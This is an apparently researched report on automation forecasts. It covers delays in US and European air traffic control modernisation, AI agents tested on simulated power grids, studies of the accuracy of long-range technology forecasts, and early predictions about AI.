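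Early delays were also a warning sign. IBM won the main contract in July 1988, and GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1990) reports that eight months after work began, the software for the new en route workstations was at least ten months late. The first workstations were due in January 1994. By November 1992, 52 months into the contract, the FAA had moved that date by 33 months, to October 1996. If the date had kept moving at the same rate, the workstations would have arrived in mid-2003. That projection would have been too pessimistic, mainly because the FAA abandoned the original system for a simpler version, which was due to enter service in October 1998.

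Reliability was one of the hardest requirements to meet. According to *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, key systems had to work 99.99999 per cent of the time, which allows about three seconds of downtime a year. IBM tried to meet the requirement with a very complicated design, and by 1994 its programmers had rewritten each line of the workstation software once, on average. The FAA later accepted five minutes of downtime a year, about 100 times the original limit.

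Successful demonstrations made the project look healthier than it was. One test required IBM to run the software on 62 workstations for 25 hours, and IBM ran it for 49. But the contract required the software to run continuously on 210 workstations. In March 1994 the software still had almost 2,100 open problem reports. IBM classed about 800 of them as serious enough to fix before formal testing, while the FAA's manager thought fixing 400 would be enough.

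Li blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight of IBM and the FAA's indecision about what it wanted. The FAA took years to settle the design of the electronic strips that would replace the paper ones. It also planned to merge more than 230 facilities into 23, then largely dropped the idea in 1993, after IBM had designed software around it. Li rejected lack of money as a cause, since Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested.

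### What survived 1994

In June 1994 the FAA broke up the project. The inspector general later estimated that the government had spent $2.6 billion on it and lost about $1.5 billion of that.

| Part of AAS | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Communications equipment for en route centres | Completed |
| En route workstations | Simplified and renamed; first site due in October 1998 |
| System for traffic near airports | Cancelled; the FAA ordered a replacement from Raytheon in 1996 |
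| Tower system | Abandoned around 1997 as too expensive to install widely |
| Final en route system, including AERA | Cancelled; some work on AERA continued elsewhere |

As Nelson remembers it, however, Congress cancelled AAS over its rising cost, even though the expected savings for airlines and passengers were far larger. He also thinks splitting the work into separate projects caused further delays. When he left the FAA in 2011, Raytheon's replacement was only just reaching the largest facilities.

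The failure of AAS is weak evidence about whether AERA's algorithms would have worked. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1988) found that the FAA had decided not to simulate the advanced functions before awarding the contract. The FAA scheduled AERA for the last stage, so when the earlier stages failed, the software had no system to run on.

Nobody found out whether controllers would have accepted AERA 3 either. It would have ended the job of controlling a sector, the block of airspace that one small team handles. MITRE discussed the plans with groups of controllers, and Nelson thinks MITRE had some success persuading them that supervising would be better than making every tactical decision. *Back To The Future*, from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes AERA 3 as a plan to replace "pesky and disruptive" controllers and compares it with today's claims about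 AI.

Conflict prediction did reach controllers, through the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). The tool predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and lets a controller test a route change before giving it to the pilot. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* dates its first deployment to January 1996, at the Indianapolis centre, and controllers there and in Memphis used the prototype regularly from 1997. Walker's *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites* (2004) reports that the production version entered service at six centres between December 2001 and April 2002. It had reached four more by early 2004, and the FAA planned to equip the rest in 2005–06.

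The 1985 forecast for AERA 1 had a lead time of eight years, so its hit window closed in mid-1995. The prototype missed that window by about half a year and the production version by more than six years. The forecast for AERA 2 and 3 was a clear miss, because URET advises the controller but doesn't choose a solution, and Nelson knew of no other AERA function in use by 2011.

The tool was still useful. MITRE analysed 37 cases in which aircraft had come too close while the prototype was running. Where the data were reliable, URET gave an average of seven minutes' warning, compared with about two minutes from the existing alarm. At the two prototype centres, the distance saved by rerouting rose from about 1,000 nautical miles a day in mid-1999 to 10,000 in January 2002, partly because of new procedures. A forecast based on the tool's first months would therefore have greatly underestimated the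 savings. MITRE also underestimated them, predicting in 2002 that the first ten centres would save 13.1 million nautical miles a year. By 2004 the FAA's estimate was over 21.6 million.

### NextGen and the current US plan

The FAA tried again with the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen), launched in 2003. NextGen was meant to make satellite navigation and digital messages the main tools of air traffic control, in place of ground radar and voice radio. AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024) quotes the FAA's claim that all major NextGen systems would be in place by 2025.

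Shepardson (2025), in *FAA 'NextGen' US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget*, reports the inspector general's finding that by the end of 2024 the $15 billion NextGen programme had delivered only about 16 per cent of its total expected benefits. Many of those benefits were probably not due until later, so even a programme on schedule might have been well below 100 per cent. But AVweb's *What Happened?* says that the FAA has postponed many key technologies to the 2030s. In AIN's *DOT OIG Report Highlights FAA's Hits and Misses on NextGen ATC Upgrade* (2025), the FAA replies that the benefits still exceed the costs, which could be true even if the programme delivers only a small part of what it promised.

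GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023) attributes recent missed milestones largely to the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic can't explain why the modernization programme turned out less ambitious than its designers intended. The inspector general's main advice for the next attempt was to set realistic long-term goals and assess the risks.

That next attempt, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, has a firm date only for the parts that involve little automation. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) says that the FAA plans to modernise radios, radar, weather equipment and training systems by December 2028, mostly with $12.5 billion that Congress provided in 2025. New software to track aircraft and optimise traffic is part of a second phase, which needs about $10.2 billion more and has no start or end date.

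By May 2026, in the first phase, the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fibre-optic cable. But it was working from 11,389 separate project schedules and had no master schedule to stop several teams from arriving at the same site at once. *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials were considering a smaller role for Peraton, eight months after hiring it for $1.5 billion to integrate the work.

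An inspector general's review of earlier FAA projects, reported by FLYING magazine, found delays of 7 to 174 months, averaging 51. A 51-month delay would move the official date from December 2028 to March 2033, but the range is so wide that the average is a weak guide to any one project.

The FAA is also buying AI software to plan traffic. Graham (2026), in *FAA awards software and AI contract as part of air traffic control*, describes a contract with Air Space Intelligence for a new system at the national command centre, which balances traffic across the country but doesn't keep individual aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reports that contractors have built simulations of US airspace from more than 20 years of data to find clashes in future schedules. In April the FAA had no dedicated funding for the wider project and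 said that no such software was on the market. Success at the command centre would show that AI can plan traffic flows, but a forecast of AI replacing controllers would need different evidence.

### Europe's moving date

The European Union began its own programme, SESAR, in the mid-2000s. Its original goals for 2020 were to triple the capacity of European airspace, halve the cost of managing each flight and make flying ten times safer. The SESAR partners then published a series of master plans. The 2015 edition extended to 2035, the 2020 edition to 2040 and the 2025 edition to 2045.

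The end date was 15 years away at the start and has been about 20 years away in each of these editions, partly because the planners kept adding to the goal. Recent editions include drones and much more automation, with software doing most routine work and people still responsible for safety. A forecaster who adopts the date in the latest plan should still consider that the next plan may well name a later one.

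Europe also has an integration problem that the United States doesn't, because dozens of national organisations run European air traffic control, with different equipment, budgets and labour agreements. A tool that works in one country may need new software connections, safety approval and negotiations with staff before another can use it.

### What a power grid already does by itself

For decades, power grids have had automatic controls that act without an operator, but mostly for decisions people are too slow to make. Relays disconnect a damaged line in about a tenth of a second. Power stations adjust their output within seconds when the frequency changes, and a central program sends them new instructions every few seconds. If the frequency falls too far, relays cut power to whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

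Engineers can also program a grid to respond to particular emergencies, for example by disconnecting a power station whenever a certain line fails. Operators handle the cases nobody has written a rule for. They decide when to take a line out for repair, how to redirect power around an overload, when to cut off customers early to prevent something worse, and how to restart the grid after a blackout.

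On 14 August 2003, neither fast automatic controls nor slower human operators prevented a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and for much of the next two hours the operators didn't realise how many lines they were losing. When the remaining lines overloaded, relays across the region disconnected equipment within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. The relays mostly worked as designed, but each protected one piece of equipment, and nothing coordinated them across the region. A system that coordinated the regional response would have to act within minutes on poor information.

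### Learning to Run a Power Network

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019 to test whether AI could take on some of the human operators' work. Each agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can change the output of power stations, switch lines on or off and reconnect equipment inside substations, which redirects power at almost no cost. Even a small grid has tens of thousands of possible switching actions. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and the run ends if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

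In one track of the 2020 competition, an opponent disconnected lines without warning. In the other, agents ran a larger grid with 118 substations and varying amounts of renewable power. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. Its agent acted only when a line was close to overload, and then simulated a shortlist of actions before choosing one. It didn't keep the grid running through every test.

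A test could last a week (2,016 steps). An agent that survives 90 per cent of such weeks would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a year (0.9⁵²). For a 99 per cent chance, it would have to survive about 99.98 per cent of weeks. The organisers made the test weeks harder than normal ones, so these figures overstate the risk on a real grid, but they show that a competition winner may be far from able to replace a control room.

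The simulator was also easier to run than a real grid in some ways. Agents received accurate measurements and could test actions on a close model of the grid they were running. Its five-minute steps left out the swings in voltage and frequency that can bring down a grid in seconds. The competitions have therefore shown that agents can do part of an operator's job, and have shown this only in simulation.

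From 2021 the organisers also asked for agents that could warn a human operator when they were likely to fail. Such warnings make an agent much more useful as an adviser, because the operator can ignore it until a warning comes and then prepare to take over. The request also suggests that RTE doesn't expect to do without operators soon.

### Dates for autonomous grids

Few published forecasts give a date for running a whole grid without people. In 2003 the US Department of Energy's *Grid 2030* described a fully automated network that would monitor and control every customer and every point on the grid by 2030. The lead time was 27 years, so the forecast counts as a hit if this happens between 2022 and 2038, and it is still open. As of late 2026, US control rooms still have operators, and many local networks have few sensors.

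In September 2025, China's energy authorities set a nearer target of having at least five specialised large AI models in extensive use across the energy industry by 2027. They also aim for world-leading energy AI by 2030. Like China's military targets, both leave open how much authority the machines would have.

Rules are also an obstacle. North American reliability standards require certified human operators in the control rooms that run the main transmission network. A utility could let software make more decisions under these standards, but it would still have to staff the control room. Utilities would also have to install remote-controlled switches and sensors, which are in short supply.

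### Why the dates slipped

| What is late or missing | Main cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AAS workstations | Software integration and changing requirements | Strong; several audits agree |
| AAS tower system | Money | Fairly strong; the FAA found it too expensive |
| AERA 2 and 3 | Software integration, since AAS was never finished | Fairly strong; nobody tested the algorithms in service |
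| NextGen | Unrealistic goals, then the pandemic | Moderate; auditors emphasise different causes |
| Current US automation phase | Money and the lack of a schedule | Strong, but the phase has barely begun |
| European plan | Integration across countries and a growing goal | Moderate; the goal changed with each edition |
| AI agents that switch power lines | Reliability of the algorithm, with certification still to come | Weak; no operator has published a schedule |

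None of these delays had a labour dispute as its main documented cause, and the causes of failure that reviewers of AAS agreed on do not include labour. This doesn't show that controllers will accept automation, because AERA 3, the system that most threatened their jobs, never got far enough for them to reject it. Similarly, certification does not appear as a main cause because most of these systems ran into trouble before their final tests.

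Better algorithms would have done little to help AAS, so forecasters shouldn't assume that faster AI progress will shorten every delay on the list. AI may help more with software integration if it can write and check code well. But it can't decide for an agency what the system should do, and IBM had to keep rewriting its software partly because the FAA hadn't settled that.

### From demonstration to service

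Only a few coordinating systems have clear dates for both a first demonstration in realistic conditions and the start of routine service. URET is the best documented. Two others are the Navy planning system at Pearl Harbor and TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange signals so that one climbs and the other descends.

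| System | First demonstration with real data | Routine service | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy planning system | June 1986 | Late 1980s | About 3 |
| URET | January 1996 | Six centres by April 2002; all planned by 2006 | 6 to 10 |
| TCAS | Airline trials in 1981–82 | US airliners from about 1990; all large ones by the end of 1993 | 8 to 12 |

These cases give a range of about 3 to 12 years. The low figure comes from a single headquarters, where officers had hours to correct a bad plan, and the high figure from equipping a national fleet with a safety system. For a system that has to work at many sites and respond within minutes, 6 to 12 years seems more realistic.

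Three cases are far too few to estimate a reliable average, and the choice of dates affects each one. Controllers in Indianapolis and Memphis used the URET prototype regularly from 1997, and counting that as service gives a lag of about a year. MITRE was already developing AERA when Nelson arrived in 1984, and measuring from that work to URET's production version gives a lag of at least 17 years.

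The table also leaves out systems that never entered service, such as DARPA's Pilot's Associate. A forecaster who used only the successful cases would estimate how long success takes without allowing for the chance of failure.

All three systems advise people, so none of them provides a measured lag for a system that acts alone. Even with an advisory system, it can remain unsettled for years whose instructions take priority. In July 2002, almost nine years after the deadline for large US airliners to carry TCAS, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb.

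## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

URET, TCAS and the navy's planning system are too few cases to show how much trust a forecast date deserves. Since 2002, however, several researchers have checked dozens or hundreds of old long-range forecasts. The success rates they found range from 14 to 76 per cent, mostly because they chose different forecasts and counted success in different ways.

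### One hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (absurd), with 3 meaning that it had not happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

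Kott and Perconti report that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts predicted human hibernation, and another predicted inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

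Albright suggested that Kahn and Wiener did well on computing because the long-running trends towards better and cheaper machines were already obvious in 1967. This supports extrapolating trends such as training compute. But missile defence depended on the same improving computers, and the forecast for it still failed. Knowing how fast a component will improve may therefore not help much in predicting when a system that uses it will arrive.

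Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95 per cent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen, partly because they assigned odds equivalent to 17–83 per cent to a separate list of "less likely" innovations. He admits the wording is ambiguous, and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict the future. If they did give each forecast a 90 per cent chance, and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 per cent every time.

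### Events near the predicted year

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test of timing. They checked about 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon and counted one as a success if the predicted event happened within 30 per cent of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39 per cent of the time, and longer ones 14 per cent. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

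According to Kott and Perconti, the researchers treated forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers and removed them, so the 14 per cent figure covers only lead times of 11 to 20 years. It is not direct evidence about a forecast made in 2026 for 2050.

Mullins, a member of the same team, later ran a larger study that covered only long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents on subjects such as technology, population, energy and the economy, and established what had happened for 435 of them. About 35 per cent of these succeeded, using the same hit window as the earlier study. The rate was 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for longer ones, so it showed no sign of the steep fall found in the earlier study.

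The hit window may hide a decline in accuracy at longer lead times. It is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 15 years wide for a 25-year one, so a longer forecast is more likely to succeed by luck. Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time on average, assuming that an event could happen in any of 59 years. On that assumption, a guess would succeed about 10 per cent of the time at ten years and 25 per cent at 25 years. The real forecasts' success rate stayed level, so their advantage over guessing was much smaller at the longer lead times.

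The success rate also depends on which documents are included. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time, but up to half of them came from two NASA reports on space, in which 34 of 65 forecasts were right. If all 65 were technology forecasts, only 13 of the other 63 succeeded, or 21 per cent, the same as Mullins's average for a random guess. NASA may have found its own programmes easier to predict because it had some control over them. The lower figure is probably a better guide for forecasting an AI system for a power grid.

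Both studies concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's conclusion covers only events that happened, because a forecast's error in years can't be measured until the event occurs. Of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, 236 had an actual date to compare with the predicted one and 187 did not. The average error therefore leaves out the forecasts most likely to have been too optimistic. For example, a forecast of human hibernation by 2000 was at least 25 years too early, but it would not count toward the average.

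### Asking groups of experts

Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent. However, almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the low rate may reflect that study more than expert opinion in general. Some of the study's forecasts were also hard to interpret. For example, its experts predicted that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers, although the US Army had already introduced the bazooka in 1942.

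Mullins writes that every method did better than guessing, but her statistical test does not support this for expert opinion. Experts' success rate was below the 21 per cent she expected from a guess, and the test showed only that the shortfall could have been due to chance.

The 1964 study was an early use of the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to improve on ordinary expert panels. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes the method as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between rounds. In a typical survey, each expert gives a year for an event, sees a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise the estimate. Mullins cites research by J. Scott Armstrong that supports keeping the experts apart. It found that forecasts from group discussion were markedly less accurate than averages of separate opinions.

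Japan has used the method on a much larger scale since 1971. About every five years, thousands of scientists and engineers estimate when hundreds of developments will happen over roughly the next 30 years. When Japanese researchers later checked the first survey, they judged that about two-thirds of the developments had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third in full. Counting partial successes therefore more than doubles the survey's success rate.

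Partial successes are a particular problem with forecasts about coordinating systems. Software that recommends settings for a region's power stations partly fulfills a forecast that computers will run the grid, but the utility still needs as many people in the control room as before.

### Two reviews by Army scientists

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result for forecasts of military technology. They collected 81 statements about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army scored the statements from 0 to 1, giving partial credit when a technology did only some of what the forecaster had described. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

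The average score was 0.76. Forecasts averaged 0.81 for command and control, 0.95 for sensing, and 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, but only 0.50 for weapons that hit targets in direct view. When Kott and Perconti combined the categories, forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical technologies.

Some forecasters contradicted each other about the physical technologies. For example, one predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. Two such pairs make up four of the nine statements about direct-view weapons, and at most one statement in each pair could be entirely true, which pulls the category's score towards 0.5. But excluding these four statements would have little effect on the gap between information and physical technologies, because the other 39 physical statements average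 only about 0.67.

An earlier review by Army scientists was less favorable. In 1992 the National Research Council completed STAR21, a study of the technologies that would matter to the Army. Most of its forecasts looked about 15 years ahead, and a separate section looked about 30 years ahead. In *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior scientists, nearly all from the Army's laboratories and research office, how the forecasts had turned out, and the overall grade was a C.

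Lyons and colleagues say that STAR21's forecasts were about right on roughly a quarter of the topics. Their full lists contain 28 topics on which the forecast was about right, 6 on which progress was faster than forecast, 27 on which it was slower, 23 on which the forecast was simply wrong and 22 that STAR21 had missed. If the missed topics are excluded, because STAR21 made no forecast about them, a third of the forecasts were about right.

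STAR21 still missed important developments, including the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communication, and soldiers' heavy use of satellite navigation. It also overlooked information security and the danger that a networked army would send its soldiers more information than they could handle. Kott and Perconti did not count developments that forecasters had missed, so a forecaster could score 100 per cent under their rules and still leave an army unprepared for the most important weapon of the next war. They say that future studies should count these omissions.

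The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when it is reviewed. Lyons and colleagues list STAR21's optimistic forecast for neural networks as both overestimated and wrong, since the Army was making little use of them in 2008, about 15 years after the forecast. In 2012, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Almost every leading AI system now uses neural networks, so the forecast looks prescient after about 30 years.

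### Why 14 per cent and 76 per cent can both be right

The table sets out how each group of researchers counted success.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | An average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event happened within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
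| Mullins | 435, of ten years or more | The same hit window | About 35% |
| Lyons and colleagues | 84 topics | Army scientists thought the forecast "about right" | 33% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | The technology was available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The biggest difference between the studies is whether a forecast for 2020 is taken to mean "in 2020" or "by 2020". If the forecast was made in 1995, Fye and colleagues would accept only an arrival between about mid-2012 and mid-2027, while Kott and Perconti would accept any arrival up to 2020.

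The rule for "by 2020" is usually more generous, because the period before the target date is longer than the hit window. Suppose 100 technologies arrive evenly over the 40 years after 1995, and a forecaster with no idea of the order predicts 2020 for all of them. Those forecasts would score about 38 per cent under the hit-window rule and about 63 per cent under the "by 2020" rule.

Some of the 81 statements also describe things that already existed. They predicted that drones would be scouts, that satellites and aircraft like the JSTARS radar plane would track enemy forces, and that a system would provide theatre missile defence. By the end of the 1991 Gulf War, armed forces had already used drones and JSTARS in these roles, and Patriot missiles against Scuds. The original authors may have had more advanced versions in mind, but the short statements given to the judges don't mention them.

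Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. When an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, the judges scored a plain statement that it would be available. This could penalize a cautious author whose condition was never met, or reward one who listed a dozen possibilities without expecting most of them to happen. Readers can't tell which effect was larger without the original probabilities.

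Partial credit made little difference to the success rate, because the judges' final scores were 0 or 1 for 71 of the 81 statements. The rate is 73 per cent (59 statements) if only scores above 0.5 count as successes, and 81 per cent (66 statements) if 0.5 is enough. The judges' leniency may matter more, but it is harder to measure. They accepted a technology that was for sale or in experimental use in any developed country, and they worked for the service that had paid for some of the research. But they gave their scores about two years before the deadline, which would have lowered the score of any technology that arrived in 2019 or 2020.

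For forecasts of coordinating systems, the useful figure depends on the question. A utility that wants to know whether a tool will be on sale by 2046 can learn something from the 76 per cent figure. The success rate of 14 to 35 per cent is a better guide for a planner choosing the year to stop training new dispatchers, because that decision depends on timing.

### Moving information and making decisions

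Hardly any of the forecasts behind the 0.81 for command and control were about machines making decisions, so the score offers little support for forecasts about AI in battle management. Kott and Perconti's appendix lists 16 command and control statements, and 14 of them are about computers, data, networks or displays. One is that commanders will be able to direct attacks by clicking on icons, which leaves the decision with a person.

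The other two statements are ambiguous about whether a machine will decide what to attack. The first is that a network of sensors and weapons will destroy an enemy from beyond the range of the enemy's weapons. The second describes systems that hover over a force to protect it, and mentions weapons fire within seconds. The 0.81 therefore provides almost no evidence about forecasts of machine command.

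The forecasts that come closest to describing machine decisions are in other categories, and most concern a single weapon. They include predictions of a gun that finds a target and fires by itself, and of small munitions that home in on tanks. Six of eight judges gave full marks to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, but a remotely controlled gun would fulfil it. One forecast is that swarms of armed drones will destroy numerous ground targets. The drones wouldn't have to divide the targets among themselves, so many separately piloted drones might count.

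STAR21 is more helpful here because it covered both networks and the software that interprets their data. Its forecasts of battlefield networks and computer speed were about right, and it underestimated distributed processing, in which many computers share a job. But it overestimated automatic target recognition and sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. The Army could collect the images for target recognition but still had no good way to interpret them. Expert systems had also progressed less than forecast, and a special computer language for controlling battles was never widely adopted.

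The pattern resembles the record of DARPA's 1983 plan, in which fast computers arrived roughly on time but machine reasoning didn't. In both cases, forecasters predicted how quickly a machine could move or process information better than how well it could decide what to do. However, only Lyons and one other person graded STAR21's section on computing, AI and robotics, so this part of the evidence is limited. The grades also predate the recent progress in AI, and automatic target recognition would probably get a better mark today.

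The gap between information and physical technologies is also less certain than the statistics make it appear. Kott and Perconti counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success, and by that measure 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones succeeded. They calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. That calculation treats each forecast as a separate test, but many of the information forecasts depended on the same trend towards cheap digital networks. Once armies had such networks, forecasts about shared pictures, linked commanders and helmet displays were all likely to come true. The 36 successes may therefore amount to only a handful of independent ones.

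A system that coordinates a power grid depends on both information technology and physical equipment. Forecasters have a good record on information technology, which includes the network that carries the grid's measurements. Crews have to install the switches and transformers that the system controls one site at a time. The software that decides which line to disconnect also processes information, but it is more like the technologies STAR21 forecast incorrectly than the ones it forecast correctly.

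### How much to learn from old forecasts

Muehlhauser doubts that studies of this kind can teach much about long-range forecasting. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study at his request, and he still found its results hard to learn from. Part of the problem is vague wording and missing probabilities, but he also points out that forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate, because there was no plan to check their work. He found no sign that the people who wrote or funded even the most prominent forecasting studies ever checked how accurate they were.

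He also objects that the studies can't show why some forecasts did better than others, because researchers did not assign forecasters to methods at random. In Mullins's sample, for instance, all the forecasts from qualitative trend analysis came from a single NASA report, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the report's subject or who wrote it. He also finds the comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. One such comparison treated world population as equally likely to reach six billion in any of 59 years. Those years were never equally likely, so beating the random guess requires very little skill.

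His last objection is that today's forecasters may differ too much from those in the studies. Modern forecasters can practise calibration and start from how often similar events have happened, which Kahn and Wiener probably didn't do, and this could make them more accurate. But someone forecasting an AI system that has never existed may have no similar events to start from, so the old success rates could be too optimistic.

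Muehlhauser prefers the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who asked experts precise questions with fixed answers. Tetlock therefore knew how often random guesses would be right, such as 50 per cent of the time on whether a president will still be in office. The drawback is the short lead times, which were mostly one to five years in Tetlock's 2005 results and under six months for most questions in his later Good Judgment Project. Accuracy fell towards chance over the first five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Muehlhauser wrote that the later project's results were compatible with a fairly slow decline at longer lead times, but that nobody could know.

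Kott and Perconti remain much more optimistic. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they repeat that forecasts are at least 76 per cent accurate, depending on the definition, and argue that long-term forecasts can guide NATO's research. In 2018, they reached their highest figure, 89 per cent, by counting as accurate any forecast that pointed to a field with significant progress and active research, whether or not the technology had arrived.

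That measure is reasonable for a research manager, who needs to know which fields are worth funding and can change course later, but poor for anyone who needs to know when a technology will arrive. It would count a 1960 forecast of fusion power by 1980 as a success, because governments still fund the research and it has made progress. The 2018 study also came from the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, who had an interest in showing that long-range research planning works. The Army scientists in the STAR21 review said that such studies told them little they didn't know, but helped them justify their programmes and budgets.

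In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) adds that numerical trends may be even easier to forecast than new capabilities. He compared weapons from longbows to tanks by the energy they could direct at a target per second, relative to the weight of the whole system. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years since. But the data scatter widely around this trend, and Kott fitted it to weapons that already existed, so its accuracy as a forecast is still unproven. No comparable measure exists, even over decades, of how well armies coordinate their weapons.

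Kott gives the Army's cancelled Future Combat Systems as an example of a failure. He argues that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology would not be ready for decades. Yet most of the forecasts that he and Perconti later scored so highly date from the 1990s, including many about the networks, displays and unmanned scouts that such a force would need. An Army planner who trusted each of those forecasts would still have had no estimate of when all the parts would work together.

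## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Few of the forecasts in those studies were about AI. Predictions about AI go back to the 1950s, and for decades the most famous ones were much too early. Since about 2021, forecasters have often underestimated progress instead, as AI systems reached scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, that most forecasters had thought unlikely.

### Early predictions

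In a 1957 lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. They had some grounds for optimism, since their own program could already find proofs of theorems, another played a fair game of draughts, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music.

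A computer took 40 years to beat the world chess champion, four times as long as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted. Whether their other predictions came true depends on what counts as an important theorem or valuable music. Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

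Simon also famously wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016), a separate study of past AI forecasts, checked the original texts and found this forecast less extreme than it sounds. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and other work in rough surroundings. Although he expected machines to become this capable far too early, his view of which jobs would be hardest to automate was fairly sensible.

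Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The prediction of his that people quote most often, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine, but Minsky denied having said it and may never have done so. The article also claimed that a Stanford robot called Shakey could travel around the Moon for months by itself, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

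In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date 16 years later, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a group studying future Air Force research thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much problem-solving "of military significance". The navy's planning systems still relied on officers for judgement in the late 1980s, so the estimate was too early, unless the group meant 1980 only as the earliest possible date.

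Famous predictions are a biased sample of what researchers believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that published predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic but that a larger early survey was not. The forum post *AI timeline predictions* adds that many early sceptics called AI impossible. They gave no date, so they are missing from the data.

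Even so, 59 per cent of the scientists surveyed in 1972 expected human-level machines by 2022. Few people would say that any computer had reached that level by then, so the majority was probably too optimistic as well.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away. A date that close can interest funders, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. They took 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Thirty-four of them (36 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

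They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data gave the theory little support.

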